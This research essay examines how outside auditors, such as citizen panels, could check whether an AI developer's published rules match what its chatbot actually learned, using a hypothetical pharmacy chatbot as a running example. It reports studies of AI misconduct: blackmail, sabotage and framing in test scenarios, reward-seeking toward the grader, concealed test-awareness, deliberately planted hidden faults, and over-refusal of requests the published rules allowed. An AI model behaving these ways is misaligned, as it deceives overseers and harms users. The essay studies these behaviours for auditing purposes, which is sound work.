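Knowing how to read an argument map is different from knowing its subject. Sutherland, McLeod and colleagues (2009), in *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics*, tested a system on nine biologists and nine people without a biology background. The system used databases with conflicting information about whether a gene is active in a particular part of a mouse embryo. It generated arguments for and against, assigned each a strength, and based its verdict on the strongest. Users saw a one-line verdict, a diagram with different arrows for different argument strengths, and the full text of the arguments.

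People had little trouble with the diagram itself, correctly identifying the strength of an argument in 47 of 54 cases (87%). But when they rated their understanding of the arguments on a nine-point scale, the median was 7 for the biologists and 3 for the others. These self-ratings don't prove that the biologists understood more, although the researchers attributed the low scores mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

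Most of the non-biologists nevertheless followed the process correctly and reached the system's conclusion. But 56% of the biologists overrode the system with what they already knew, especially in a second task, where they disagreed with how far the researchers had told everyone to trust each source.

The non-biologists did better by that experiment's standard because the task was to follow the system, but an audit needs people who do what the biologists did. Someone who doesn't know about medicines could follow every arrow in the pharmacy's map to the conclusion that R2 is a good rule, and report that the reasoning was clear. A pharmacist might reject the map at once because a leaflet can't account for everything else a patient is taking.

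Overriding a diagram is useful only when the expert is right, and Sutherland and colleagues did not measure whether the biologists were right. Even people who knew formal methods well were overconfident when they judged the robot's rules. Experience doesn't make up for a poor format either, since professionals still missed more items in risk diagrams than in tables. In an audit, experts who reject part of a map should therefore say which fact they relied on, so that someone else can check it.

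The study was small, and some of the biologists worked on one of the databases involved. It also doesn't show whether diagrams help experts more than text does. Nine of the 18 participants preferred to see arguments as graphs, and eight preferred text. A third of the participants used the verdict, the diagram and the text together to decide whether the gene was active.

### The hours an outsider has

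Students in the successful courses had far more time and help than most outside auditors would get:

| Course | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton seminar (Cullen and colleagues) | about 100 hours, including classes | three instructors for 15 students, with written comments every week |
| Melbourne course (Twardy) | 20 to 40 hours of set homework, plus classes and practice exercises | tutors marked two of the six problems in each homework set |
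| Carnegie Mellon classes | two lectures on diagrams, then weekly homework | comments from teaching assistants, and model answers online |

The Princeton figure includes a three-hour class and the students' own estimates of their homework time. It matches an estimate quoted by van Gelder and colleagues that significant changes in a person's abilities take at least 100 hours. The Melbourne homework figure is the time the course asked students to spend, and the course's founder doubted that they spent nearly that long.

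A citizen panel that meets for four full days to audit a chatbot's objective has about 28 hours, and its members need most of them for the objective itself. A journalist with two days to write a story has about 16. Neither could fit in even half of the Princeton training. Providing feedback, which Twardy called the bottleneck, would also be a problem. At Princeton's ratio, a panel of 30 people would need six instructors, and van Gelder says that people with the skill to teach mapping are in short supply.

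Even trained people need a long time to map a text. Twardy estimated that mapping a two-paragraph argument with confidence takes at least 30 minutes. Claude's constitution has perhaps 26,000 words, which is about 130 such passages if two paragraphs come to 200 words, and mapping them all would take 65 hours. The real figure would be lower because not every passage contains an argument, but an auditor would still have to choose a few important passages to map.

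A shorter general course may not be enough to improve how panel members evaluate arguments. The training in *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* would fit a panel's schedule, since it consisted of an introduction to common biases, some practical tips and eight practice tasks with feedback. It improved students' scores on a test of rational thinking, but they got no better at evaluating arguments than students who had learned a reading strategy. The researchers recommend adding explicit teaching about the structure of arguments and common fallacies.

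Long training makes more sense for people who audit repeatedly. A consumer organisation that examines several chatbots a year could train two or three staff and use their skills in every audit. They could draw their own maps of a developer's reasons, as the students in these courses learned to do.

A panel that meets once would probably do better to recruit people who already know the subject, since that knowledge takes years to acquire. For the pharmacy, the panel would include a pharmacist and someone who takes several medicines, and everyone would get a short lesson on what the arrows mean and how to circle matching words. No study has tested such a panel.

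## Checking that the published rules match what the model learned

Suppose the pharmacy's panel scores each sample reply correctly, spots the gap in R5 and notices that a dangerous dose with a stock warning earns full marks. Its members still know only what the chain published. The chain may have trained its chatbot on material that differs from the published rules, and the chatbot may have learned something different from both.

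A developer makes choices at every step between a document and a trained model:

```
Published document
   |   people or AI models turn it into working material
   v
Grading instructions and training texts
   |   an AI grader scores the model's answers
   v
Scores
   |   the developer weights them and adds other rewards
   v
Total reward
   |   training adjusts the model
   v
Trained model
```

The public can usually read the published rules and talk to the model, but developers keep most of the steps between them private. Even a well-drawn diagram of the pharmacy's five rules covers only the published document.

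### Turning the document into training material

In Bai and colleagues' original version of Constitutional AI, the published principles went almost directly to the grader. Developers have since added more material between the principles and the grader.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI broke the behaviour it wanted into small rules, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and had an AI grader apply them. They wanted to fix a problem with human feedback, where people labelling answers without precise instructions can end up teaching a model to be too cautious or to lecture its users. The rules scored 97.1 on the F-measure, compared with 91.7 for human feedback. That is a good argument for detailed grading rules, but it also means that much of what "not judgmental" means in practice depends on the details of those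 rules.

Rubrics add still more detail. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes criteria written for each question. In one method covered by the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers extract these criteria from web pages. A developer training on 50,000 questions with question-specific criteria would have 50,000 rubrics. Anyone could read one of them, but reading them all would be as impractical as reading the preference labels that Bai and colleagues wanted to replace.

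The pharmacy could go wrong here without changing its published rules. An engineer who needs a simpler test for R3 might instruct the grader to check only whether the reply mentions a pharmacist. A reply that mentions a pharmacist only as someone who can order more tablets would then avoid the penalty, even though the grader followed its instructions correctly.

A developer can also turn its document into training texts for the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude's constitution. For one set, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent users who needed advice on a difficult problem. Claude drafted a reply to each user, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. For another set, AI models wrote documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs that live up to it.

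The researchers tested models in invented situations where an AI could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. A model trained on advice that had gone through the final rewrite did such things about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewrite. Outsiders reading the constitution would have seen the same document in both cases.

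### Adding up the rewards

The next steps are scoring and weighting. An AI grader can misapply a clear rule, as the pharmacy's grader did with R3, and outsiders rarely see the individual scores. Even a developer's own scoring model can judge unfamiliar cases poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues used one to select good training examples, the results were worse than with a simpler filter. They think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging how an AI should behave in those situations.

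The developer then combines the scores with other rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer directly, so the reward is simply

$$r = \text{match}(y, \hat{y})$$

where *y* is the known correct answer, *ŷ* is the model's answer, and *r* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats this as a rubric with a single criterion. Developers have good reason to use both kinds of reward, since the survey reports an experiment in which a mixture worked better than either alone. But the weights in the mixture can change what the published rules achieve.

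Suppose the pharmacy chain wants short replies, because customers read them on their phones, and adds an unpublished bonus. If *S* is the score under R1 to R5, *L* is 1 for a short reply and 0 for a long one, and *b* is the size of the bonus, the total reward is

$$R = S + bL$$

A reply that gives the right dose, cites the leaflet, pleases the customer and tells them to ask a pharmacist earns 4 points under the published rules, but the advice about the pharmacist makes it too long for the bonus. Without that advice, the reply earns 1 point plus the bonus *b*, which is more than 4 whenever *b* is above 3. Training then pushes the chatbot to leave the advice out. R3 is still in the objective and the grader applies it correctly, but a panel that had studied only the published rules would wrongly predict that the chatbot gives the advice.

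Rewards from outside the document shape behaviour, though not always for the worse. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. OpenAI reports that its models now learn to do this during reinforcement learning anyway. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that fully aligning an advanced model will require, among other things, a way to ensure that the rewards are consistent with the constitution. If the people who train the model consider this work unfinished, outsiders can't safely assume that the rewards and the constitution already match.

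### What developers disclose about training

Anthropic writes in the preface to Claude's constitution that the document plays "a crucial role in our training process". Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, discussed the details in an episode of *Scaling Laws* with Rozenshtein and Frazier (2026). Anthropic uses the constitution both in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude Why* gives more detail than either source, including the steps for making the training texts, the size of several datasets and the results of leaving steps out, but it mostly reports experiments on older models. Anthropic says it has used these techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, but that statement doesn't describe how it trained any particular model.

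OpenAI discloses less about training and more about testing. It deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the Model Spec because the recipe may change when the intended behaviour does not. It also leaves out some of its internal policy distinctions. These omissions are a sensible way to keep a public document readable, but they mean an auditor cannot learn from the Model Spec how OpenAI taught a particular rule.

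Timing also complicates the check, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead and revises it often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August that changed the guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises, and a larger reorganisation followed in October. An auditor who catches a model breaking a rule therefore needs to know which version of the Spec OpenAI trained it on. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether training failed or the rule is too new for the model to have learned.

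Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, before using it in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Outsiders could therefore criticise the rules, but could not learn from Microsoft's existing models whether training on them works.

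### How much the text leaves open

Even a developer that used its published document word for word would have to interpret it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the need for interpretation causes problems. Three of the five researchers had links to Anthropic, but they tested OpenAI's Model Spec because it was then the only detailed public specification.

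The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write more than 410,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, somebody wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). To measure disagreement on a request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one.

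They then checked whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. Three AI graders, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each read the whole Spec, and they judged the answers by majority vote. An answer failed if they found that it broke the Spec or that its compliance was unclear. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 requests.

| Requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
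| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| The twelve models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| The OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is interesting because when five models give very different answers, at least one should be acceptable. If all five fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found conflicts between rules. For example, the Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so for some requests a model breaks one rule by helping and the other by refusing.

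However, five failures don't prove that the rules conflict, because models from the same developer may share a weakness. The percentages also don't show how often ordinary users run into conflicts, since the researchers wrote every request to provoke one. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then.

The graders' own disagreements may matter more to an auditor. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3, an OpenAI model, 36%. Any two of them agreed on about 72% of answers on average. That sounds respectable, but graders that flag answers at these rates would agree 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

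$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

One disagreement was over a home-school science curriculum that the model wrote for a parent who wanted evolution and climate change left out. The o3 grader found nothing false in it, while Claude judged that omitting two well-established theories broke the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than carelessness. A panel of parents could easily disagree in the same way.

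A developer that trained one model with each of these graders could therefore get noticeably different models from the same document. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites an argument by Buyl and colleagues that when principles are vague or conflict, how they are applied depends on the choices of the people who label answers and on the training algorithm. Outsiders who read the principles don't see how this was settled.

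Sometimes the Spec's wording leaves too much open even when nobody disagrees about what it means. One user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. The OpenAI models all refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and the graders passed every answer. But some models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. That difference matters a lot to a frightened person, and something other than the Spec's wording must have produced it.

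OpenAI's own testers also found that adding rubrics to the Spec made grading more accurate. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had an AI grader check whether answers followed the Spec and gave it a short rubric for each test, although they write that the Spec should be enough in theory.

### Learning something other than the rules

A model can learn the wrong lesson even if the grading instructions are faithful, the grader makes no mistakes and no other reward interferes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

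A chatbot could likewise learn to aim for high scores from its grader instead of helping its users. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect, because such a model behaves identically to a helpful one as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. For example, one pharmacy chatbot might add the warning in R3 to protect customers, and another might add it because warnings score well. An auditor who tests them only on cases that the grader scores correctly will get the same replies from both.

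Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They trained a model on invented documents saying that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then counted how often the model did what each side wanted. They ran this test on versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often than earlier ones did.

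Because there was no safety training, this is limited evidence about chatbots the public uses. It does show that a model can move towards the grader's wishes as training goes on, which a document describing what the developer wants would not reveal.

Kutasov and colleagues have more encouraging results, because some of what they taught carried over to situations unlike those in training. They compared several sets of training texts on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests:

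| Training texts | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | about 3% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour in nearly identical situations barely helped. Explanations helped far more, and the best texts showed the AI advising a person on a dilemma instead of facing temptation itself. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks.

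This is decent evidence that a document that gives reasons can influence a model well beyond the cases it mentions. It also suggests that auditors should be wary of a perfect score on a familiar test. Training directly on cases like the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct but didn't improve the results of separate audits, so a developer could improve the score without fixing most of the problem.

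Asking the chatbot about its rules is also an unreliable way to check what it learned. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to behave better, but they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A pharmacy chatbot might accurately recite R3 as the chain's policy without applying it.

Other researchers have had less success with training documents. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before the later stages of training. The bad documents made the model worse on questions close to their subject, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies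 used different models and documents, so the results don't contradict each other outright. But they mean nobody can assume a document has shaped a model just because the developer trained on it.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the successes in that paper evidently did not solve the problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026).

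### What a public document makes possible

Publishing the rules is still useful. Zhang and colleagues could look for conflicts in OpenAI's rules only because OpenAI had published them. They also found behaviour that seemed to break the rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec they should have presented views from across the range of opinion. The Spec gave a similar example, in which the model should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The refusals were arguably right, because the Spec also requires factual accuracy. But then OpenAI should change or clarify the rule, and nobody outside the company could have argued for that without a public text.

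OpenAI points out that a company can change a published rule only by doing so openly, and reports that many changes to the Spec have come from public feedback.

Some of the Spec's promises are about training. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An outsider can't check this by chatting with the model, since a reward for time on the site might show up only as a slightly more engaging tone. But if a leak or a lawsuit revealed such a reward, the published promise would make it much harder for OpenAI to call it normal business practice.

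Non-experts can also check some of the model's behaviour. Guo and Wolfe published 596 test conversations covering 225 specific requirements in the Spec, each with a short rubric. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A reply with one haiku passes and anything else fails, so a non-expert can mark it. Like the displays of outcomes in the smart-home experiment, the test gives people a concrete result to judge.

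Guo and Wolfe marked the tests at scale by having GPT-5 Thinking score each answer five times from 1 to 7. They took the median score and counted 6 or 7 as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. By OpenAI's own measure, each of these models broke the published rules in at least 11% of the tests.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the models and also received the highest score. It may have been the most compliant, and the researchers had checked the rubrics against human judgements, but an outside auditor would want a second grader from another company. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use. The tests are also mostly simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model, so a chatbot could pass them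 all and still fail to help a customer who describes an overdose without calling it an emergency.

### What an auditor needs besides the document

For the pharmacy, each further kind of access would answer a question that the five rules leave open:

| What the auditor gets | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Grading instructions | Whether any mention of a pharmacist satisfies R3 |
| Weights and a list of all other rewards | Whether a bonus for short replies outweighs R3 |
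| A random sample of training texts and scored replies | Whether the grader applied the rules correctly |
| The version of the rules used for each model | Whether a broken rule was too new for the chatbot to have learned |
| Freedom to run new tests | Whether the chatbot behaves well in cases the chain didn't choose |
| A way to report faults and test the repair | Whether the chain changed the chatbot or only the document |

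The sample should be random because a developer that picks its own examples will pick good ones. The sample would also suit non-experts better than most of the other items. A pharmacist who knows nothing about machine learning could read 50 scored replies and notice that the grader accepts useless warnings, but working out how a dozen rewards interact requires a specialist.

The Model Spec describes OpenAI's models, but people use products that add memory, custom instructions, and safeguards such as monitoring. If the pharmacy's website has a filter that blocks dangerous doses, testers who use the website will learn that the whole system works today, but not whether the chatbot would give those doses if the filter failed. They need access to the chatbot both with and without the filter.

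Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic cautions about its own experiments. A model's writing doesn't always reveal that it has recognised one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They used the tool when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Lindsey adds that newer models can reason more without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching problems.

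Tools like this could partly make up for missing training data. Anthropic has deliberately trained models with hidden faults so that investigators can practise finding them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams of people investigated a model that exploited the biases of reward models and concealed this. In a similar test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI investigators with the translation tool did better than those without it and could succeed without seeing the faulty model's training data. But the tool needs access to the model's internals, which the public doesn't have for Claude or ChatGPT. Its sentences are also an AI's interpretation, which somebody has to check by other means.

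The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. When OpenAI finds that training has taught behaviour inconsistent with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Either change can be legitimate, because sometimes the rule is wrong, but an auditor who reports a fault should learn which one changed and why. In the pharmacy's case, the panel could send the repaired chatbot the original message about the paracetamol overdose and a few new messages that describe an emergency in different words. If the chatbot gives the emergency number only in reply to the original message, the chain has probably trained it on the panel's example without fixing the underlying problem.

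## How to test whether a diagram improves an audit

No published experiment appears to have planted faults in a real AI training objective, then shown it to some non-experts as text and to others as a diagram. That would be the most direct test of whether outsiders can audit a graph of an objective, and researchers have already built most of the parts for it.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) showed 51 people, recruited online, two constitutions for AI, which are close to the material an audit test would use. Participants said which one they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI across the United States, and rated both for moral grounding, consensus and coherence. Another 50 people rated individual principles. These questions measure what people like, and a reader can rate a constitution as coherent without noticing that two of its principles conflict.

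*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) comes closer in its task, but it had only three readers. A programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification, without knowing that the researchers had planted three faults in it. All three readers noticed the ethical fault, surveillance with a buried opt-out. Only the programmer noticed the security hole, and nobody clearly identified the contradiction about how the software should process data. This sample is too small to prove much, but parents may well be better at noticing harm than at noticing conflicts between rules. An experiment that planted only one kind of fault could then give the wrong impression of what parents can do.

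### Planting the faults

The experimenter should start with objectives that developers use. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are public, and a rubric for a single question is short enough to show in full. The experimenter will need to excerpt long documents, and each excerpt has to include every exception to its rules. Otherwise readers will flag gaps that the excerpting created.

The pharmacy's objective shows three kinds of fault worth planting:

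| Kind of fault | Repaired version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The emergency rule applies when a customer *describes* something that needs urgent help | It applies only when the customer *says* it is an emergency |
| Conflict | Replies gain a point for citing the leaflet | They also lose a point for mentioning any printed document |
| Wrong incentive | Replies lose points for a dose above the leaflet's limit | They lose points only for a missing warning |

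The two versions in each row differ only in the fault, so any difference in how often people flag them comes from the fault, not the topic or wording. Each participant should see only one version from each pair, because seeing both would reveal the fault.

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) describes a similar procedure for software designs. An AI agent planted nine defects in each document: three missing decisions, three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in a separate conversation, and three defects visible in the document itself. The researchers also added seven or eight decoys, which looked like the conflicts but concerned requirements that the document already met. To check that the conflicts could not be found without the conversation, they had reviewers look for them in the document alone. An audit experiment needs to check instead that a careful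 reader can find every planted fault in the pages participants receive. For example, participants could not find a bonus for short replies if the pages left it out, whatever format the pages used.

Someone else should confirm that the faults are real. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original experiment design next to a copy with a planted flaw and chose the sounder one. They were then told what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. Pharmacists could make the same checks for the pharmacy.

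The excerpts assumed to be sound need checking too, because real training objectives can contain faults that nobody planted. Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, asked students to find planted defects in a program and then inspected 158 apparent false alarms by hand. Three of those alarms had exposed a real defect that nobody had known about. Counting them as mistakes would have penalised the students who found it.

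The planted faults should also vary in size. If every fault is glaring, readers will find nearly all of them in any format, so a diagram can't help them find many more. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four.

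### Choosing the formats and the people

All formats must carry the same information. Wang and colleagues generated their text and their graph from a single argument map. Before the experiment, two people checked 180 of the graphs and found five structural problems, all involving too many lines. This check matters more for a diagram of a training objective, because one misplaced line can change a rule.

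If people audit better with a diagram than with dense prose, that may only be because the prose was badly written. The experiment should therefore also test a table and well-organised text that has headings and puts each exception next to its rule. People looking things up in security risk assessments did better with tables than with graphs, so a table is the harder comparison.

A jumbled diagram is a useful fourth format. Cullen and Sharma used one to show that boxes and colours alone didn't make an argument more persuasive. Shuffling the branches of a decision tree would change the rules, so a fairer jumble would keep the full wording of each rule in its own box and scatter the boxes so that their positions mean nothing. If its readers find as many faults as readers of the real diagram, the benefit comes from splitting the text into pieces or from novelty, and the developer doesn't need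 to draw the links.

Participants should be the people who would do the real audit. If the developer says that parents can check how a chatbot treats children, the experimenter should recruit parents. Computer science students are easier to find, but their results would be weak evidence about parents. Each participant also needs a short lesson in the format they will use, and the lessons should all be the same length.

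Each participant should use only one format, because someone who has used a diagram may go on picturing it when reading text. Having each person try both would halve the number of people needed, but the first format could affect results with the second. A similar effect seems to have occurred in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), where 34 Italian students inspected two video game specifications a week apart, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. Both groups did better the second time, but students who began without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, compared with about 7% for those who began with it. Working with ChatGPT first had apparently reduced what they learned.

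### What to record

For each excerpt, participants should say whether they would approve it. If they wouldn't, they should mark the faulty rule and describe a conversation in which it would cause trouble. They should also say how confident they are, and the computer should record how long they take.

Asking for the conversation guards against lucky hits. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), an AI reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 code changes with planted defects that reached it. Its stated reason named the planted defect in 44 of those cases and something else in the other two. Human auditors who reject a rule out of general unease would produce more such hits, which a developer couldn't use to repair anything.

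The question about approval matters because people don't always act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed less with the AI's wrong ratings than with its correct ones, but they rarely changed their own ratings. Similarly, an auditor might doubt R5 but still sign the report, which would leave customers no better protected.

Recording participants' confidence in their verdicts is useful mainly for checking whether they are more confident when they are right. If people who use a diagram become surer of both their right and wrong verdicts, the developer will receive reports that are more convincing but no more accurate.

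The experimenter should publish the main comparison and the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. In a small experiment on safety standards, dropping one awkward question changed the apparent result, and an experimenter who hopes a diagram works can usually find a question whose removal favors it.

### When finding more faults makes an audit worse

Suppose the experiment produces these results, which are invented:

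| Measure | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy if 90% of excerpts are faulty | 53% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% are faulty | 65% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy if 5% are faulty | 78.5% | 64.8% |

On a balanced set, people who used the map are less accurate, because their extra false alarms outweigh their extra hits. A press release could still truthfully report that they found a fifth more faults.

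Accuracy can mislead as well, because it depends on how many faulty excerpts the experimenter chose to include. With these rates, the map group is more accurate whenever more than 60% of the excerpts are faulty. Zhou and colleagues made nine in ten of their solutions faulty, which would have favoured this map. When only 5% are faulty, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time, more often than either group.

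Psychologists use a measure called *d*-prime to separate the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from a general readiness to flag things. The idea is that every excerpt gives the reader some feeling that something is wrong. The feeling varies, but on average it is stronger for faulty excerpts, and the reader flags whatever passes a personal threshold. *d*-prime is the distance between the average feeling for faulty excerpts and the average for sound ones, in standard deviations:

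$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% is at 0, 60% at 0.25, 35% at −0.39 and 20% at −0.84. This gives

$$d'_{\text{text}} = 0 - (-0.84) = 0.84$$

$$d'_{\text{map}} = 0.25 - (-0.39) = 0.64$$

A reader who can't tell faulty rules from sound ones scores 0. The map readers flag more rules but are worse at telling faulty ones from sound ones. If the text readers lowered their threshold until their false alarm rate was also 35%, they should find about 68% of the faults, compared with the map readers' 60%. A developer could therefore get more hits by telling text readers to flag anything doubtful. The calculation assumes that readers' feelings about faulty and sound rules follow two bell curves of equal width, so the experimenter should report the raw rates as well.

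The false alarms become expensive when faults are rare. Suppose a long specification has 2,000 rules, of which 5% are faulty:

| | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rules flagged (out of 100) | 50 | 60 |
| Sound rules flagged (out of 1,900) | 380 | 665 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 8% |

Auditors using the map find ten more faults but also raise 285 more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. The extra work could be worthwhile if one of those ten faults would have harmed a customer. But the false alarms could also give the developer an excuse to stop reading the auditors' reports.

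Real reviewers face the same trade-off. The study of astrophysics code compared several AI models as reviewers, which caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. The researchers chose it anyway, which is reasonable when a false alarm only leads to another round of automated review, but a false alarm from a citizen panel takes up people's time.

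### How many people the test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in the hit rate from *p*₁ = 50% to *p*₂ = 60%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of announcing one that isn't there. If each person judges one faulty excerpt, the number of people per format is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

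Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 55%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The test needs about 390 people per format.

Having each person judge more excerpts reduces this number, but 20 judgements from one person are worth less than one judgement each from 20 people, because a careful reader tends to be careful throughout. If *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same person, the experimenter needs

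$$n_{\text{people}} = \frac{390 \times (1 + (m-1)\rho)}{m}$$

With 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.1, that is 390 × 2.9 / 20, or about 57 people per format.

| Faulty excerpts per person | Correlation | People per format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 390 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 74 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 131 |

Only faulty excerpts count towards the hit rate, so with a balanced set those 57 people would each read 40 excerpts, half of them faulty. At two minutes per excerpt, this takes each person 80 minutes. With four formats, the experiment needs 228 people. A small pilot should come first to estimate the correlation, because the number of people needed more than doubles if the correlation is 0.3. The experimenter also needs many different faults, because a result from 20 faults could depend on a few that happen to suit the diagram.

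This is an affordable experiment. Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 171 people to detect a medium-sized effect and ended up with 204.

### Comparing a diagram with other help

A developer could spend the cost of a diagram on something else, so the experiment should also compare the diagram with other aids.

Worked cases have some of the best evidence. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people recruited online corrected an agent that collected coloured balls in a small grid and had to avoid lava. After each round, most of them compared the old agent with an updated one. Some saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, and others saw them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 42.0% of the first group and 72.7% of the second correctly preferred the old agent.

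That 31-point gain is larger than most of the gains from diagrams, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the gain. But a program chose the revealing boards using the true scores. No formula gives the true value of a pharmacy chatbot's replies, so people who know how customers get hurt would have to choose the revealing conversations.

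Concrete cases can also clarify what a panel is arguing about. *PolicyCraft* (2024) cites research in which such cases helped people see whether they disagreed because a policy was ambiguous or because they wanted different outcomes. Disagreement points to a fault in the wording only when it comes from ambiguity.

Searching for counterexamples by hand has worked less well so far. In the robot experiment by Hurley and colleagues, it doubled the time people took without significantly improving their accuracy. AI models can do some of the searching instead. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method in which models from different companies apply the same written rules to real conversations. Where the models disagree, the rules are probably ambiguous or incomplete. This would help auditors find the vague parts of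 a long document, but it can miss a clear rule that is wrong. For example, every model might agree that R5, read literally, doesn't cover the customer who describes an overdose.

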